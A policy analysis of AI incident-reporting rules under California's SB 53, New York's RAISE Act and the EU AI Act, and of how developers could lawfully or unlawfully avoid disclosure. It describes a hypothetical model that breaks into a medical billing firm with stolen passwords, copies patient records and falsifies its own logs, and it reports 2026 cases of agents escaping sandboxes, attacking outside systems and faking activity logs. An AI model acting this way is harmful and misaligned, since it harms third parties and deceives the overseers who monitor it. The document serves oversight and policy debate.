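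Outsiders know least about the computing power behind each model, the passages a company blacks out of its documents, the risk summaries it sends only to officials, and its decision on whether an event counts as an incident. A developer can lawfully withhold a good deal about each of these, which makes unlawful withholding harder to spot.

### What outsiders cannot see

Coverage under the state laws depends on training compute, but developers don't have to publish it. Even the transparency report that SB 53 requires can leave it out, as AGORA's copy of the law shows. Outsiders can be confident that OpenAI is a large frontier developer without knowing which of its models are frontier models, and only those need a transparency report.

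Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations and keeps it for internal use. It then uses 4 × 10^25 operations to train a smaller model on the large one's outputs, and sells the smaller model. SB 53 doesn't mention compute used for a different model that supplied the training data, so the company could conclude that the model it sells needs no transparency report. A court might disagree, but nobody outside the company would have the figures needed to challenge that conclusion.

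Redactions are easier to notice. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. New York has the same rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. SB 53 does not require an official to approve a redaction beforehand.

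Some redactions are justified, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. But a company could give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing test result. LAist describes trade-secret claims as a common way for AI companies to avoid sharing information about their models. Readers can at least see where a passage has been redacted, but no such mark appears when a developer avoids detail by writing only that it "applies appropriate safeguards."

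The public sees none of the summaries of risks from internal use. In California they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict them to staff with a "specific need to know", and they are exempt from public records requests. If a developer sent one vague paragraph every quarter, or stopped sending anything, only a few officials would know. The duty also covers only assessments the company has made, so a company that rarely assesses its internal use has little to summarize. Its safety framework must explain how it assesses these risks, but the company writes the framework itself.

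Finally, the developer is usually the first to decide whether something was an incident. Members of the public can also file reports with the state, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review them, as it does developers' reports. The victim of a cyberattack also may not know which model was responsible, let alone whether that model deceived its developer.

### One event under three laws

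A hypothetical developer has more than $500 million in revenue and sells a frontier model in the United States and Europe. In early 2027 it uses the model internally to repair software. Without permission, the model uses stolen passwords to enter a medical billing company's servers and copies the records of 40,000 patients, some of them European. It also edits its own activity logs to hide this. Repairing the damage costs $3 million, and nobody is hurt. The developer's engineers find the altered logs on Monday, 1 March.

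In California, a developer would not have to report the theft of records alone. It must report loss of control of a model only if this causes "death or bodily injury". It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, but on the natural reading, only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The event might be reportable because of the altered logs. SB 53 covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its monitoring, but only if this demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". One engineer might say that a model able to hide an intrusion could hide a far worse one, while another might call it a minor bug in a billing system. The developer decides which view to accept, and if it accepts the second, the state will probably never learn that it made this decision.

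New York's definition is the same, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, but its deadline leaves less room for delay. The 72 hours can start when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If a committee took until 10 March to decide the question, the developer might argue in California that it discovered the incident only then and had until 25 March to report it. That argument would be weaker in New York, where the engineers' knowledge on 1 March could already have started the 72 hours.

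The EU's AI Act covers different consequences. It defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Those rights include the protection of personal data, so copying Europeans' medical records would probably qualify as a serious incident, whether or not the model had deceived anyone.

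| | Decisive words | Is the event reportable? | Deadline, if the facts were clear on 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Only if the altered logs demonstrate such a risk | 16 March |
| New York | The same, plus "reasonable belief" | On the same condition | 4 March |
| EU | "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" | Probably | "Without undue delay"; 6 March under the Code of Practice, if it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach |

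Greater damage does not necessarily make an incident reportable. Both states would require a report if the intrusion had injured a single patient, but probably neither would if it had cost $900 million, injured nobody and involved no deception.

The EU AI Act also has a gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If the model in the example had been experimental, the developer could have argued that it had no obligations to the Commission.

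A developer that reported the event in the EU but not in California could be obeying both laws. If it believed that the altered logs showed a serious new danger and adopted the milder reading to escape a report, it would be avoiding its duty, but its conduct would look the same from outside.

### The agents that reached outside systems

In 2026, several developers had to judge real events of this kind. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's Claude models broke into three outside organizations, according to Engadget, and Meta disclosed similar breaches. Reuters tied OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that SB 53 covered none of these cases.

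Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that, in the state's view, the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The law is slightly broader than that account suggests. The exception for evaluations applies only to deception, and only when the evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The attack was therefore arguably reportable, if the faked logs demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published that finding.

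OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly, so the case is evidence that developers can miss incidents, not that they conceal them. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that other developers found similar incidents soon after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that some had not been looking. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

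Both states' reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows, which gives companies an incentive to monitor their agents less closely so they have fewer incidents to report. A promise of close monitoring in a company's safety framework would limit this incentive, but the company decides how much to promise.

OpenAI's notice to Australia shows how long discovery and notification can each take. The access took place in June 2026. OpenAI discovered it in August, at least 32 days later, and notified Australia on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after discovering it. The delay did not breach any of the frontier AI laws discussed here, because none of them required that notice. If they had applied, New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed before 10 September, while California's 15-day deadline might not have. Neither deadline would have shortened the wait before discovery.

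California's narrow definition of an incident was partly a concession. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that late amendments limited some types of incident to those that "actually result in harm". In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his expert panel recommended widening incident reporting and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

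OpenAI has also asked for a stricter law. In August it became the first major developer to call for changes to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The request is evidence that OpenAI does not want to preserve this gap, although it came only after the attack had made the gap obvious. It also concerns monitoring, and a developer may not have to report every event it must monitor for.

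### What is known about reports under SB 53

California has published almost nothing about the incident reports it has received, not even a count. Its first annual report is due from 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymized and aggregated information. The incident reports themselves, like the summaries of internal use, are exempt from public records requests.

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who oversees the law as the committee's chair, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". That may be too sweeping, since anyone can read the published frameworks, but it fairly describes the confidential duties.

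The annual report may not help much, because a report of no incidents could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers missed an incident, or that they decided it fell below the threshold. The state cannot count an event unless the developer or someone else reports it.

### What could bring avoidance to light

OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to California's attorney general in an official investigation, which is the most informative figure so far. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had discovered. If the public knew of only the 27 incidents that Xinhua mentions, about two thirds had remained hidden.

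Some of the more than 50 incidents may have been trivial, and perhaps none met SB 53's definition, so OpenAI did not necessarily break a reporting duty each time. Reuters reports that OpenAI published a framework in September that promised to err on the side of transparency about such incidents.

An investigation usually needs a visible event to start it. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the subpoena as part of an inquiry that began with the Hugging Face attack. A developer whose agents had stayed inside its own network, or whose victims had noticed nothing, might never have received a subpoena.

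From 2028, Illinois's annual audits will take place whether or not there has been a scandal. Auditors with access to unredacted material could notice a missing risk assessment or a redaction that hides a broken promise. Audits are less likely to expose undisclosed compute, because a company that wrongly considers itself outside the law will not hire an auditor.

Auditors may also not be fully independent of the developers they audit. Illinois bans financial ties between them, but the developer still chooses whom to hire. Rif Saurous of METR told California's Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that they can keep working with them. A developer can also limit an investigation that needs its permission. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26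 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Newsom's panel suggested that California consider having state officials, rather than developers, assign evaluations to auditors.

New York will receive its own summaries of internal risks every three months by default, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office that receives them can pass them to other authorities, and the state's new AI enforcement unit could use them to decide which companies to question. New York could also compare its summaries with California's. A developer would struggle to explain why it described the same internal system as risky to one state and harmless to the other, but the comparison would reveal nothing if both summaries were equally vague.

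The European Commission is best placed to find undisclosed compute. Providers of general-purpose models must record the compute they used for training and give that documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. The state laws do not require anyone to publish this figure. The Commission might keep it confidential, and it has no duty to tell California or New York that a model exceeds their threshold.

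### How little silence proves

No public case yet shows a developer hiding an incident it knew was reportable, sending California a false summary, or misstating its compute to escape a state law. This is reassuring only to the extent that such a case would be likely to become public.

Suppose developers had hidden ten reportable matters, each with an independent 5% chance of exposure. There would be a 60% chance that the public had heard of none of them. Someone who initially thought ten hidden cases and no hidden cases were equally likely should, after hearing of none, raise the probability of no hidden cases only from 50% to 63%. If each matter had an 80% chance of exposure, as a missing safety framework might, the chance of all ten staying hidden would be about one in ten million, and hearing of none would be nearly conclusive evidence that there were no hidden cases.

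These probabilities are invented, but they show why the lack of relocations is much stronger evidence for skeptics than the lack of exposed concealment. The lack of exposed concealment is not evidence of widespread avoidance either, because honest developers would have no concealment to expose.
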